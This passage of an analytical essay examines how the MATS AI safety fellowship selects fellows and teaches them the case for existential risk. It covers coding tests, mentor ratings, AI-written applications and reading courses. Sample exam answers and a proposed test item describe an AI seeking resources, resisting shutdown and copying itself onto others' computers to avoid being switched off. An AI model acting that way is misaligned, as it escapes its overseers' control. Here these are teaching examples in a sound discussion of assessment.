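MATS's results fit the first of these much better than the second. So coding skill may help modestly across the whole applicant pool, but CodeSignal probably doesn't strongly predict who does well. If mentors choose less well than these invented numbers assume, selection hides less of the test's predictive power, and the test looks even weaker.

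Selection could also explain the negative correlation with mission alignment, but only if mentors gave mission alignment a lot of weight. With the same invented numbers, if mission alignment mattered about as much to admission as the coding score did, selection could produce a correlation of −0.25 even if the two were unrelated among applicants. If mentors barely considered it, selection would account for less than half of the effect, and applicants who coded better would probably have been somewhat less committed to begin with. Kidd says that a growing share of mentors care mainly about execution, so the second possibility is hard to dismiss.

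Researchers have argued for years about the same problem with the GRE, a standardised test for admission to American graduate schools. Critics point to successful scientists who scored badly on it. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (Small, 2017) uses computer simulations to show that such people should exist whenever success depends on several qualities. Small also found that the correlation between scores and success among admitted students depends as much on how a school selects them as on any causal link in the wider pool of applicants.

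*Predictive validities* (2009), by contrast, argues that correcting GRE results for range restriction makes the test look more useful for real decisions than it is. Analysts often make this correction, which in one report raised a correlation from 0.25 to 0.50. The article's reasoning is that a test that predicts poorly among students will probably predict poorly among applicants too. This argument seems right for a mentor choosing among ten finalists who can all program, but it is less convincing for the first round of a programme with 2,000 applicants, some of whom can't program.

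How well MATS's composite score predicts stream rankings depends on which applicants are included. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 among all applicants to the empirical track in summer 2026, but 0.68 among those who reached the streams. The higher figure is partly circular, because a stream can't rank an applicant whose composite score kept them from reaching it.

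### An outside check

Besides ratings of fellows, technical tests can also be checked against the take-home test that Anthropic and OpenAI set for Megastream applicants, which is an independent measure of research engineering. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares the take-home scores of the 87 people who completed the test with their earlier scores. The correlation with the take-home score was 0.15 for the CodeSignal score and 0.05 for the composite, and neither could be distinguished from zero.

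This result is a problem for CodeSignal because it doesn't depend on mentors' opinions of fellows. Both exercises involve programming, yet people who did well on one did only slightly better on the other, if at all. But these 87 people had already passed several rounds of selection, which may have affected the pattern of scores. Applicants with higher mathematics scores were noticeably less likely to finish in the top half of the take-home. A likely explanation is that some of them had reached the test because they were strong in mathematics, despite being weaker engineers than the rest.

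MATS could get a more reliable answer by giving every applicant the test and hiding the scores from mentors until they had rated their fellows. Mentors could then no longer admit or reject anyone because of their score. Some distortion would remain, because mentors would still pick people partly for skills that go with coding.

### What the whole application predicts

CodeSignal is only one part of an application. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines it with education and a count of the skills on each applicant's CV. For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0 the analysis adds scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. It reports R², the share of the variation in mentors' ratings that the features account for together:

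| Cohort | Fellows | R² | R² after correcting for sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 0.08 | about 0 |
| 8.0 | 67 | 0.34 | about 0.23 |
| 9.0 | 55 | 0.26 | about 0.12 |

MATS's summary puts the figure at under 25% in every cohort, which contradicts two of the three values in its table. But R² is too high in small samples, because a model with many features fits some of the noise. Nine columns of random numbers would account for about 14% of the variation among 67 fellows. The last column applies the standard correction, assuming MATS used all the features it lists (five for cohort 7.0 and nine for the others). The summary's "under 25%" is therefore more accurate than the values in MATS's table, though this appears to be a coincidence.

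MATS concludes that ranking applicants precisely near the top is largely guesswork. That is reasonable for applicants with similar scores, but even a weak predictor can help a programme that rejects most people. If an R² of 0.12 (a correlation of about 0.35) held across the whole pool, the top tenth of applicants by score would perform, on average, 0.6 standard deviations better than the average applicant.

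Most of the limited predictive power seems to have come from human judgement. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* compares the four scores that human reviewers gave each applicant with a language model's counts of the skills the applicant was familiar with, had applied or was expert in. The human scores had an R² of 0.16 in cohort 8.0 and 0.18 in cohort 9.0. The language model's counts had an R² of 0.05 and 0.06, hardly more than random numbers would. MATS points out that the comparison is unfair to the newer method, because the rubric for summer 2026 turns this information into much richer scores. MATS hadn't yet applied the full rubric to earlier cohorts when it switched to language-model scoring.

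References predicted ratings weakly too. According to MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, the 32 fellows in cohort 9.0 with a referee from an AI safety organisation averaged 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the others. Fellows with a referee from academic machine learning averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for the rest. The second result fits employers' complaint that professors call all their students brilliant, though both differences are small enough that chance could explain much of them. Knowing that a fellow had a referee from an AI safety organisation did not improve the prediction once MATS had the reviewers' scores.

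### Predicting who publishes

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* examines whether similar features predict which fellows have at least one publication after the programme, a more objective measure than a mentor's rating. The AUCs look respectable, at 0.72 for cohort 6.0, 0.76 for 7.0, 0.78 for 8.0 and 0.75 for 9.0.

MATS tested each model on the same people it had used to build it, so these figures are in-sample. The samples are also small. Cohort 8.0's has 21 people and cohort 9.0's has 87, of whom only 13 had published, partly because they had had about six months to do so. With nine features and 13 published fellows, a model built on random numbers should reach an in-sample AUC of about 0.75, the same as the real one. MATS warns that the figures are likely optimistic, but they may also be only weak evidence that the application predicts publication at all.

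The strongest single predictor in cohorts 8.0 and 9.0 was the reviewers' score for past publications, and MATS recommends keeping it. People who have published will plausibly publish again, since they know how to finish a paper and often have collaborators waiting. A programme that wants papers should probably consider this score. But it would mostly be choosing people who might have published anyway, and Ines, the invented bank engineer, would get credit for a paper whose idea came from someone else.

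### What the mentors' ratings measure

All of MATS's evidence about predicting performance also depends on how well mentors' ratings measure it. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* analyzes the four ratings using principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that accounts for the most variation. In each cohort from 6.0 to 9.0, one combination accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation, and all four ratings contributed to it about equally. MATS interprets this as a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression influences each rating.

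Differences between mentors could produce the same pattern. If a generous mentor gives mostly nines and a strict one gives mostly sixes, the four ratings will be correlated even if each mentor distinguishes between skill and motivation. Comparing fellows only with others under the same mentor would remove this effect, but many mentors have only a few fellows.

The four ratings are too distinct to support MATS's claim that predicting the overall rating is essentially the same as predicting any one of them. A shared component of 60% to 69% implies an average correlation of only about 0.5 or 0.6 between any two ratings, and a second component accounts for another 21% to 23%. The ratings also differed in how they correlated with CodeSignal scores in cohort 7.0, at −0.29 for mission alignment but only −0.06 for domain skill.

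Even so, the overlap is a serious problem for anyone using the ratings to compare understanding with skill. Suppose a fellow runs excellent experiments but can't explain why AI might be an existential risk. Her mentor sees the experiments every week but may never ask her about the risk. If he likes her work, he may well give her an eight for AI safety knowledge, and MATS would then count her as evidence that skilled fellows also understand the subject.

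Mentors' ratings are only weakly related to another measure of success, the scores reviewers give to the research plans fellows write during the programme. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations between the two of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0. The plan scores' correlation with later publications was close to zero. Either the plan scores are mostly noise, or planning research, impressing a mentor and publishing are largely separate achievements. If they are separate, a programme has to decide which one it wants to predict before it can judge whether a test works.

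The ratings are also a poor guide to whether fellows have improved. Kidd claims in *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* that mentor ratings have consistently risen, but the averages MATS later published fell in cohort 8.0. They were 7.20 for cohort 6.0, 7.34 for 7.0, 7.16 for 8.0 and 7.52 for 9.0. Kidd may have had earlier cohorts or only the technical ratings in mind. Mentors may also come to expect more as fellows improve, which could keep the averages flat.

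MATS has meanwhile given more weight to the research-taste test, based on the same kind of limited evidence. In summer 2026, MATS found that the test predicted which applicants streams would rank, with an AUC of 0.63. Streams ranked 47% of the applicants who exceeded expectations on it and 12% of those who fell below. The test had almost no correlation with the composite, so it probably measures something different. But CodeSignal had predicted mentors' choices at least as well, and MATS had no ratings yet for anyone who took the research-taste test, so it is still unknown whether the test predicts good work.

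### Selection elsewhere

Experienced people also find it hard to judge newcomers without a test. Lawrence Chan's post *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) argues that AI safety researchers take rejection too seriously. It includes a note from an anonymous senior researcher about 60 junior people they had met before 2021, all already motivated by AI safety. The researcher rated how promising each had seemed at the time and how promising they seemed now, on a ten-point scale.

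The ratings changed by 0.05 points on average, so the researcher had been neither too harsh nor too kind overall. But the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37 points, which is large when most of the ratings lay between 5 and 8. Of the two people who now looked best, one had originally seemed somewhat above average and the other below average. The researcher reconstructed the first ratings from memory, knowing how some careers had turned out, so the real first impressions may have been less accurate than the reconstructed ones.

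Chan's post also describes Beth Barnes, who was running the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center and thought she had probably missed the usual admission threshold on the coding test for a machine-learning bootcamp. At the bootcamp, she worked alongside people with strong reputations as programmers and found she wasn't much slower. She wrote that, as a manager, she usually cares most about how fast someone is improving, which is harder to assess than what they can do now. Stories like hers come from people who succeeded, so they show that a test can miss someone good but not how often that happens.

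Student groups in effective altruism have had similar trouble with their introductory fellowships, which are discussion courses with no research. Organisers at Yale compared fellows' interview scores with how involved they later became in the group. The correlations over four rounds were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07, and the organisers decided to be less selective. With about 15 fellows a round, they could have missed even a fairly strong relationship.

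Organisers at the London School of Economics had more success with a group interview in which applicants discussed an article and worked through an estimation problem. Interview scores and prior understanding of effective altruism both predicted how well fellows did overall. Scores for altruism, career prospects, open-mindedness and commitment did not. The sample was small, and the interview closely resembled the discussions that facilitators later rated. That resemblance may suggest that research fellowships should test applicants on the kind of work they will do as fellows. A timed programming exercise involves only part of that work.

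American MD-PhD programmes train doctors to do research. *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, by Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, studied 4,659 graduates nationally and 593 from two universities, so small samples can't explain its results. It looked at college grades, scores on the medical school entrance test, the length of any gap before starting and several personal characteristics. None of these, alone or together, predicted how students did in the programme, how much research they did later or where they ended up working. This held even when the researchers compared only the top and bottom fifths.

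That study suggests that among serious candidates, a slightly better score is a poor reason to prefer one applicant to another. It doesn't show that MD-PhD programmes could admit people at random, because everyone in the study had got into one. For a fellowship, this would be a reason to use a coding test as a minimum standard and other criteria to choose among those who pass.

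## Can understanding of existential risk be measured?

Fellowships have tests for coding, even if the scores predict little about who will do good research, but no comparable test for conceptual understanding. People who disagree about what MATS fellows understand have therefore had to rely on their memories of talking to the fellows.

### Three impressions of MATS fellows

Habryka said that half of MATS fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk, and that their eyes glazed over when he tried to discuss AI strategy. Kidd replied that, in his experience, the claim about half of them was incorrect, though he expected that the average fellow now spent far more time on experiments, relative to reading about strategy, than three years earlier. Lermen, who had been a fellow twice, called Habryka's claim "sadly somewhat true". He had met people in the 2025 cohort who seemed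 never to have thought about existential risk, but he believed most fellows were very concerned about it.

Lermen's two statements are compatible, because a fellow can be very worried about AI and still be unable to say how it would cause a catastrophe. Habryka and Kidd may also have different standards for an adequate explanation. Suppose a fellow says, "AI could become smarter than us, and then we might lose control of it." Kidd might accept that, while Habryka might want to hear why such a system would act against people. Lermen, Habryka and Kidd had also each talked to different fellows, whom they had not chosen at random.

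The few numbers that bear on the dispute measure engagement or motivation rather than understanding. Lermen polled his 2025 cohort about a new book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, and found that a significant minority seemed to have pre-ordered it. He thinks this is a pretty good sign of serious engagement, but some people buy books they never read, and some who didn't order this one already know its arguments. In winter 2023–24, mentors rated the median fellow's commitment to reducing AI risk at 8 out of 10, and gave 85% of fellows at least a 6. A 5 meant the fellow might switch to something else if safety work became too inconvenient. These ratings also predate Habryka's claim by almost two years.

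None of the three mentions having tested anyone. MATS could measure fellows' understanding with little effort by giving an anonymous one-hour test to 40 fellows, chosen at random from a cohort of 100, in their last week. If half of them failed, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a failure rate of a half from one of a quarter. Fellows would have no reason to cram for a test that couldn't affect their careers. Habryka and Kidd would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a pass.

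### Four questions and no internet

Lermen wants to test applicants before they get in. They would answer some basic questions without the internet or a language model. His four examples, slightly reworded, are:

1. Why could a system trained with reinforcement learning develop a drive to seek power?
2. Why might training give an AI strange and unpredictable preferences?
3. Why would you expect something smarter than us to be very dangerous, or why not?
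4. Why should we expect to get only one critical attempt at alignment, or why not?

He also suggests letting applicants pick a prominent thinker in AI safety and set out that person's basic views from memory.

One commenter objected that people can do great work on existential risk without believing in it. The objection applies more to how someone might mark the test than to the questions. The last two questions explicitly allow the answer "no", and the first two ask only how something could happen, which a sceptic can explain as well as anyone. But Lermen also says he is pessimistic about people who haven't concluded, from thinking about AI, that it is existentially dangerous. A marker who shared that view could easily give sceptics low marks.

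The first question shows what a marker has to distinguish. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and the training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. An applicant who has memorised an answer might write:

> Power is useful for any goal. An AI can't do its job if someone switches it off, so it will resist shutdown and collect resources. This is called instrumental convergence.

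This is the standard argument, but it leaves out reinforcement learning. It would apply equally well to a chess program, and chess programs don't resist being closed. An examiner who asked about this would soon find out whether the applicant understood the answer.

An applicant who understands the argument might write:

> Training reinforces whatever behavior worked. Suppose an agent learns on thousands of long software tasks, and it finishes more of them when it gets extra computing time or access to more accounts. Training will then reinforce getting those things, whatever the task was. The agent may keep getting them where nobody wants it to. I wouldn't expect this from a chess program, because nothing it can do in a game gets it more computers.

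A well-informed sceptic might write:

> I accept that training can reinforce grabbing resources. But the habits it reinforces are tied to particular settings, and an agent that learned to request extra computing time won't necessarily want power in general. Developers can also penalise it for taking more than it needs. I expect any bad habits to be narrow, and people to notice and correct them. I'd change my mind if an agent started acquiring access in settings very different from its training.

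The sceptic should get the same mark as the second applicant. Both explain how training could produce the behaviour, and the sceptic also identifies the step that might fail and makes a prediction that could turn out wrong. The marker could press the sceptic on whether penalties might just teach an agent to hide what it takes, but should press the second applicant equally hard on why a habit from software tasks would spread to everything else. A sceptic who wrote only that AI is software and doesn't want anything should fail, and so should the applicant with the memorised answer.

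Most markers at an AI safety programme will probably believe in the risk, so the programme would have to check for bias. It could remove names from the papers and have a believer and a sceptic mark each one separately. If the believer consistently gave sceptical answers lower marks than the sceptic did, the test would partly be measuring agreement with the marker.

At 15 minutes per applicant, one person would need about 200 hours to mark tests from the 804 applicants who reached the streams in summer 2026, but only 47 hours for the 189 whom at least one stream ranked. MATS could therefore most easily use the test at the end of selection, as a check on applicants whom mentors already wanted.

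### Putting risks in order

The risk-ranking score that MATS used in summer 2026 is a much quicker measure. MATS calls it a theory-of-change score, although applicants can rank risks without knowing how to reduce them. The table divides applicants into fifths by score.

| Applicants by score | Average score | Got a test, an interview or a ranking | Ranked by a stream | Share of the third column that a stream ranked |
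|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 15.8% | 3.8% | 24% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 18.5% | 5.3% | 29% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 26.1% | 8.4% | 32% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 26.9% | 10.5% | 39% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 30.7% | 15.1% | 49% |

The AUC was 0.65 among all applicants and 0.61 among those on the empirical track who reached the streams. The score therefore kept about three-quarters of its advantage over chance, and seems still to help at that last stage, although MATS concludes that it adds little by then. The last column of the table also supports this. Among applicants who had interested at least one stream, those in the top fifth were twice as likely as those in the bottom fifth to end up on a ranked list. Perhaps having thought about the risks helps applicants in interviews, or perhaps high scorers have just spent more time around people in AI safety and know how to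 talk to them.

The score would work reasonably well as a first screen. If MATS had rejected everyone in the lowest fifth, it would have cut 449 applicants, only about 17 of whom a stream had ranked. The score would be a poor way to choose fellows, because streams ranked only 15% of the applicants in the highest fifth.

MATS's measures of involvement in AI safety predicted less. The number of kinds of activity that applicants listed, such as courses and research programmes, had an AUC of 0.53, hardly better than chance. MATS points out that one substantial programme can count the same as three superficial ones. Years of involvement had an AUC of 0.60, but only 1,235 applicants gave a usable answer, and the margin of error overlaps with the risk-ranking score's.

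MATS couldn't rely on the details of what applicants had done either, because a fault in the form meant that people who reported being in a research programme were asked follow-up questions about courses, and vice versa. For future rounds, MATS suggests asking what applicants have built, published or contributed. Those answers would show depth better, but selecting on them would also favour people who had already found someone to give them a chance.

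Agreement with the reference order can differ widely from understanding, as an invented example shows. Suppose the form lists five risks, and an applicant's score is the percentage of pairs they put in the same order as MATS. The reference order is loss of control, engineered pandemics, seizure of power by a small group, cyberattacks and job losses. Ines, the invented bank engineer, thinks the argument for AI systems seeking power is weak, so she moves loss of control down to fourth and keeps the rest in order. She gets seven of the ten pairs right and scores 70, which would put her in the middle fifth. An applicant who has noticed that AI safety people worry most about loss of control, and guesses the rest sensibly, could score 100 without being able to explain any of the ranking.

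MATS asked these questions to find out whether applicants work on AI safety for the right reasons, and the ranking doesn't show that either. Ines wants to spend her career working on existential risk, while the applicant who scored 100 might want a job at an AI company.

The AUC is also the wrong measure for this purpose, because it shows how well scores predict whom streams chose, not who did good work. Mentors' later ratings of AI safety knowledge partly reflect a general impression of the fellow, so they won't show clearly whether high scorers understood more.

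The form also asked applicants to explain their top three choices in writing, which comes closer to testing understanding than the ranking does. MATS has nearly 2,000 of these explanations. It could have people grade a few hundred on the quality of the reasoning, regardless of the order the applicant chose, and check whether those grades predict anything that the risk-ranking score doesn't.

### What the research-taste test added

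The research-taste test does ask people to reason, but about research rather than existential risk. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, by a fellow in the OpenAI safety team's stream, describes the version MATS used for autumn 2026. Over about an hour and a half, applicants read about a fictional AI-related scenario, came up with hypotheses and decided which follow-ups to prioritise. The fellow thought it mainly tested whether people could reason well without being overconfident or giving too much weight to irrelevant information.

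In the summer 2026 version, streams ranked a larger share of applicants at each higher grade. MATS found that they ranked 12% of applicants with the lowest grade, 21% of those who nearly met expectations, 28% of those who met them, and 47% of those with the highest grade. The scores of ranked and unranked applicants still overlapped a great deal. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* gives an average of 54.2 for applicants whom a stream ranked and 50.4 for the rest.

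The test may add something to the composite score. According to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the first of its two parts raised the AUC from 0.625 to 0.676. The risk-ranking score added less, and the number of safety activities added nothing. The margin of error included zero in every case, though only just for the research-taste test. The people who took it also had better composite scores than those who didn't, so the test might work differently in the whole applicant pool.

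MATS could use the same format to test understanding of existential risk, by giving applicants an unfamiliar threat model and asking what is wrong with it. For example:

> A company trains an AI system to run its data centres and rewards it for low electricity bills. The system therefore copies itself onto other companies' computers, so that nobody can switch it off.

A good applicant would notice that the story doesn't explain why a reward for low bills would make the system want to survive. They might supply the missing step, for example that the system had learned to plan years ahead and expected its replacement to waste electricity. Or they might argue that no plausible step exists. Believers and sceptics could both do well, and memorising standard arguments would not prepare anyone for it.

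Such a test might not predict which applicants mentors want. The nearest thing MATS has to a test of written argument is probably its writing test in policy and governance, which about 82 applicants took in summer 2026. MATS describes the scores as visibly higher among ranked applicants, but in its table both groups average 3.2. With only 16 ranked applicants, the comparison is weak evidence either way.

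### Coaching and language models

The commenter who objected to Lermen's questions also thought they would be easy to game. An applicant could memorise four good answers in an evening, and taking away the internet wouldn't prevent that. New questions and follow-ups would make this much harder. Someone who can explain on the spot why the argument doesn't apply to a chess program has learned the argument, even if they learned it only to get into the fellowship.

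Understanding is harder to fake than motivation. MATS tells prospective applicants that the strongest candidates show "clear mission alignment", but anyone can write a sincere-sounding paragraph about wanting to reduce existential risk.

Written answers are much less reliable as a test of understanding now that language models can explain the case for existential risk fluently. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* used Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, on applications for summer 2026. Pangram flagged at least one answer from 37% of applicants. It flagged 22% of the explanations of applicants' top three risks, compared with about half of the answers on technical governance.

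Streams ranked 5.1% of the people whose risk explanations Pangram flagged as AI-written and 9.7% of the others. MATS can't tell whether reviewers penalised AI writing or whether the flagged applicants were weaker. Pangram also makes mistakes, especially with people who use AI to correct their English. If it wrongly flagged 2% of human-written explanations, about 30 of the 430 people it flagged would have written their own. MATS later banned AI writing, but enforcing the ban still depends on detection.

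MATS marked 24 people as having cheated with AI tools on the research-taste test. They averaged 64.2, almost exactly the same as the applicants who exceeded expectations honestly, while everyone else averaged about 51. Some of the 24 may have been strong applicants who would have done well without help, and others may have been caught because their answers were suspiciously good. Still, anyone who cheated without getting caught probably did well too. Streams ranked only three of the 24.

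Coaching applicants to get selected can be hard to distinguish from teaching them to do better research. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is by a fellow who had no machine-learning or AI safety experience on their CV and spent 20 to 25 hours writing about 4,500 words for nine streams, eight of which rejected them. The fellow thought one essay was the main reason for the OpenAI interview, which lasted 25 minutes and mostly assessed research taste. They advise future applicants to choose a topic that few others will write about, propose something the original paper doesn't suggest, and explain how each result would affect what they did next. Choosing an unusual topic mostly helps an applicant stand out, while working out what each result would change also improves the research.

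Lermen also wondered about a harder-to-game measure similar to karma, the points LessWrong users get when others vote for their posts and comments. Karma rewards people who have written about AI risk at length, where readers can challenge them. It also rewards being funny, posting often and saying what the forum's readers already think. An engineer or academic who had never used the site would have none. If MATS counted karma, applicants would start posting to collect it.

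A programme could instead wait to assess fellows until it knows them better, since nobody can cram for three months of regular conversations with a research manager. According to MATS, a memo by Chris Ackerman, one of its research managers, argues for filtering graduating fellows more aggressively on mission alignment. The memo doesn't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell how he would measure alignment or what would happen to fellows who fell short. MATS would have the most influence when fellows apply for the funded extension. By then it would already have paid for the first three months, and fellows who wanted the extension would have a strong incentive to sound committed.

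## Can understanding be taught during a programme?

A programme could admit people for research skill if it could teach them the case for existential risk in their first few weeks. Lermen doubts this would work. He has little hope that a one-hour course is all someone needs if they have never thought hard about AI, and he thinks programmes may have to select people "who already get it". Because AI is now so visible, he would expect many people to have considered where it might lead.

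That gives more reason to doubt such people's interest than their ability to learn. Programmes also usually offer far more than an hour. *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* describes an introductory course with eight weeks of readings and a final project. Groups of four to six people meet for an hour and a half each week, for a total of roughly 12 hours of discussion on top of the reading.

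ERA, the Cambridge fellowship, tried a much shorter introduction in 2023, when the programme covered nuclear war, climate change and pandemics as well as AI. It opened with a two-day workshop on the main concepts of existential risk, its ethics and the methods people use to study it. Some fellows had never explicitly engaged with the subject, and the organisers thought the workshop brought newcomers up to speed rather quickly. After eight weeks, fellows rated their satisfaction with the knowledge they had gained at 8.4 out of 10 on average, and with their gain in research skills at 7.1. The gap is consistent with the idea that a programme can teach arguments faster than skills, but ERA also ran far more sessions on the arguments and, by its own account, did not succeed with its sessions on research methods. The ratings also measure fellows' satisfaction rather than how well they could explain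 the arguments.

### How MATS has taught the arguments

In June 2023, MATS asked 69 incoming fellows to take Alignment 201, a follow-up to the introductory course, with a teaching assistant and four online discussions. Lermen, one of the fellows, remembers a safety course as compulsory, but *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, reports that about a quarter of the fellows attended none of the discussions and only about 15% attended all four. Many mentors had set their own reading, and some told fellows to give the course low priority.

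MATS replaced the Alignment 201 course that winter. The course suited people with varied backgrounds who were studying remotely, with little time and light supervision, and MATS thought it could do better for fellows who lived and worked in the same place. MATS gave another reason when it published the new reading list. Alumni who had reviewed the summer fellows' research plans found the fellows much better at planning the work than at explaining how it would reduce risk.

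The new course consisted of seven weekly discussions of 60 to 90 minutes, which fellows attended unless they opted out. In the second week, they discussed an argument by the writer and grantmaker Holden Karnofsky that AI could defeat all of humanity, and had to say which of its premises would need to be false for the conclusion to fail. The third week covered how many attempts people will get at alignment, which is also one of Lermen's four test questions. The reading list included work by sceptics of AI takeover and of AI regulation. A fellow who did the work would have been well prepared for Lermen's test, although MATS wrote the reading list for people who had already taken an introductory course.

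The median fellow went to four of the seven discussions, and 57% would have preferred fewer. One fellow found them basic for anyone who already read LessWrong. Another said each discussion took about half a day, including the reading, which became much harder to spare as deadlines approached. Others wanted better facilitators or more technical readings. MATS might have avoided some of these complaints if it had grouped fellows by what they already knew, as the introductory course does.

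For summer 2024, MATS cut the discussion series to five weeks and marked a few readings as essential. MATS estimated that the required readings for the winter week on research priorities took over two hours, and that the essential readings for the summer week on supervising AI systems whose work people can't evaluate took 26 minutes. It also planned to make attendance opt-in, to avoid taking time from fellows who were unlikely to benefit. But a fellow who has never thought about existential risk is probably among the least likely to sign up.

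Lermen says that by summer 2025 fellows no longer had to take a safety course before they arrived. That autumn, Kidd said that MATS had tried strategy workshops and reading groups many times, but that they had usually drawn less interest than its seminars, some of which feature well-known AI safety strategists, and he asked for suggestions. Fellows hear the arguments in seminars, but they can attend a whole series without having to explain any of those arguments themselves.

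The research plan is harder to avoid, because every fellow has to submit one. Since at least summer 2023, the plan has had to include a threat model, a theory of change and a schedule of work. In winter 2023–24, alumni marked the plans out of 100, with 20 marks for the threat model and 40 each for the theory of change and the planned work. Ines, the invented bank engineer, would have had to write the part her proposal left out or lose 40 marks.

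The median marks that winter were 15, 32 and 32, so fellows did as well on the theory of change as on the planned work. The summer reviewers had seen a clear gap between the two. The strategy discussions may have contributed to the change, but so may a workshop on theories of change, a different group of fellows or more generous markers. Fellows can also borrow the threat model from their mentor, and they need to explain only the one their project addresses.

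### What fellows say they learned

MATS asked the winter 2023–24 fellows to rate themselves from 1 to 10 on four qualities at the beginning and end of the programme. Mentors rated them on the same qualities halfway through.

| Quality | Average change in self-rating | What a 10 meant | Mentors' average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical depth | +1.53 | World-class skills for the chosen research | 7.4 |
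| Breadth of knowledge | +1.93 | Could pass as fluent in any major alignment organisation's agenda | 6.9 |
| Research taste | +1.35 | Could lead a research team | 7.2 |
| Theory of change | +1.25 | Understands many of the forces shaping AI development and has a well-developed theory of change | 7.0 |

These self-ratings are weak evidence because fellows' standards can change as they learn. Suppose a fellow rates her understanding of AI risk a 6 when she arrives. By the end she realises how much she had missed, and would now rate her earlier understanding a 3 and her current understanding a 5. She has improved by two points, but the survey records a drop of one. MATS suggested this as a possible reason why some fellows' ratings fell. Self-ratings can also overstate improvement if people who have just worked hard for ten weeks want to believe they learned something.

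There was also no comparison group. About a quarter of the fellows said they would otherwise have spent the winter doing alignment research on their own, and they would presumably have learned something from that too. Mentors gave ratings only once, so the ratings can't show whether fellows improved. No question covered whether fellows could explain why AI might cause human extinction, although the one on theory of change came close.

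A general wish to report progress should raise all four results, so their order is more informative than their size. Theory of change came last. It also scored low in summer 2023, when Rocket and colleagues asked different questions. Fellows then rated the improvement in their ability to develop a theory of change at 5.9 out of 10, compared with 7.0 for adjusting the direction of their research. Fellows in both cohorts therefore probably learned less about how their work would reduce risk than about how to do it, unless their standards rose faster for theory of change than for the other skills.

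Surveys from other courses can also be biased by how responses are collected. *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* covers a ten-week course that taught machine learning and safety together, mostly to undergraduates. Graduates had to complete the survey to receive their final stipend payment, and people who dropped out weren't included. The organisers acknowledged that this biased the results.

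MATS could learn much more from a simple experiment. It could teach a random half of the fellows the arguments in the first week and the other half in the sixth, and test everyone in the fifth. The markers wouldn't know who had already taken the course. With 50 fellows in each half, the experiment would reliably detect a difference of a little over half a standard deviation. A smaller difference probably wouldn't justify dropping a selection requirement.

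### Why fellows would rather write a paper

Seven half-days of reading and discussion take up only about 7% of a ten-week programme, but a fellow can skip them without weakening anything an employer or funder will see. When the summer 2023 programme ended, 75% of fellows still considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment. The following winter, over 60% did, more than cited any other obstacle.

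The winter fellows worried less about publications at the end of the programme than at the beginning, while the summer fellows had worried more by the end. MATS thought this was because the winter fellows concentrated on publishable projects rather than changing direction repeatedly. That is an improvement for someone about to look for a job. But a fellow who drops her project in week five because she realises it won't reduce any risk has shown the judgement that critics of MATS want, and she will probably produce less in her three months.

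Mentors can increase this pressure. A mentor's reference may count for more than a paper, so it is hard for fellows to ignore a mentor who tells them to skip the safety course.

Fellows also want a place in the six-month extension. When Kidd described the low turnout at strategy events, one commenter suspected that competition for extension funding was the cause. Kidd agreed that fellows had to compete, but replied that the pressure might not be that large, because MATS had accepted 75% of all fellows into the extension in the latest programme. The commenter asked how many had applied.

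The proportion of the whole cohort that got an extension rose from 42% (25 of 60 fellows) in summer 2023 to 57% (36 of 63) in winter 2023–24. Among those who applied, however, the success rate was already 76% in the first cohort and was 72% in the second. A one-in-four chance of missing out still matters to a fellow when six months of funding is worth about $46,000 at the autumn 2026 rate.

MATS could make competition for the extension reward understanding more by giving more weight to fellows' research plans. In summer 2023, it based its decisions mainly on mentors' endorsements, research plan grades and whether fellows had found outside funding. In the following cohort, most of the marks on a plan were for the threat model and theory of change. MATS would need to improve the marking first, because later plan scores had little relation to mentors' ratings or publications.

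MATS could also build strategy into fellows' existing work. When it first tried out research managers, they asked each fellow every week about progress, obstacles, computing needs and feedback for the mentor. They could also have asked what would make the project not worth finishing. One fellow in winter 2023–24 did say that a research manager had encouraged them to think about theory of change. That winter, Nanda's trainees spent a month on interpretability before he chose who would continue. One of their discussions was about whether the field was useful at all, so anyone deciding whether to spend years on it had a good reason to attend.

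### What a bootcamp teaches instead

ARENA's technical curriculum has none of these problems with attendance, because the exercises are what participants come for. In 2025 its five weeks covered these subjects:

| Week | Subject | What participants do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (optional) | Neural networks | Build and train small networks, and write the code that adjusts them |
| 2 | Transformers and interpretability | Build the kind of network behind language models, then study what goes on inside one |
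| 3 | Reinforcement learning | Train agents on rewards, then use similar methods on a language model |
| 4 | Evaluations | Design tests for dangerous behaviour and run them on language models |
| 5 | Final project | Carry out a short project or reproduce a paper |

One shorter version was CAMBRIA, a bootcamp in New York in July 2026. Its three weeks were based on ARENA's curriculum and focused on interpretability and reinforcement learning, according to the events list *Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker*.

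Bootcamps can teach quickly partly because participants find out within minutes whether their code works. Someone who misunderstands the argument for existential risk gets no such feedback and needs another person to notice the mistake and press them on it, so the quality of facilitators matters much more in a discussion group than in a coding class.

Still, ARENA's technical weeks teach some of what a fellow needs to assess the argument. In the third week, participants train an agent on rewards and see that training reinforces whatever earns the reward, intended or not. In the fourth week, they write a threat model before they design a test for it. A good teacher could use either exercise to ask whether a much more capable system would seek power, and where the comparison with a small agent fails. These discussions might reach engineers who would not sign up for a reading group.

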